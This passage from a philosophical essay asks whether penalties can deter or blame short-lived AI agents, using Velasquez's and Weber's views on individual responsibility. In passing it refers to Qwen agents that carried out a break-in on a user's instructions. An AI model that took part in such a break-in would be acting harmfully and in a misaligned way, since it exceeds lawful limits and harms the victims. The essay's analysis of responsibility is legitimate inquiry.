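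This reply works for deterrence but not for blame. Velasquez could accept that a fine changes what a system does and still deny that the system deserved it. Individualists about responsibility can add that if AI agents have no motives of their own, Weber's reason for stopping at individual people does not apply to them. An inquiry into whose choice led to the break-in should then continue past the agents to the user who gave the instructions and the firms that built the models.

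Deterrence also requires a goal that lasts until the penalty arrives. The Qwen agents had been gone for months by the time the FBI arrived, so a penalty could no longer affect anything they had been trying to do. An instance that exists for twenty minutes may respond well to a penalty within that time, such as a blocked connection. A lawsuit that takes two years can influence it only if it cares about something that will still exist then, such as its owner, its model's other copies or a company's bank account.
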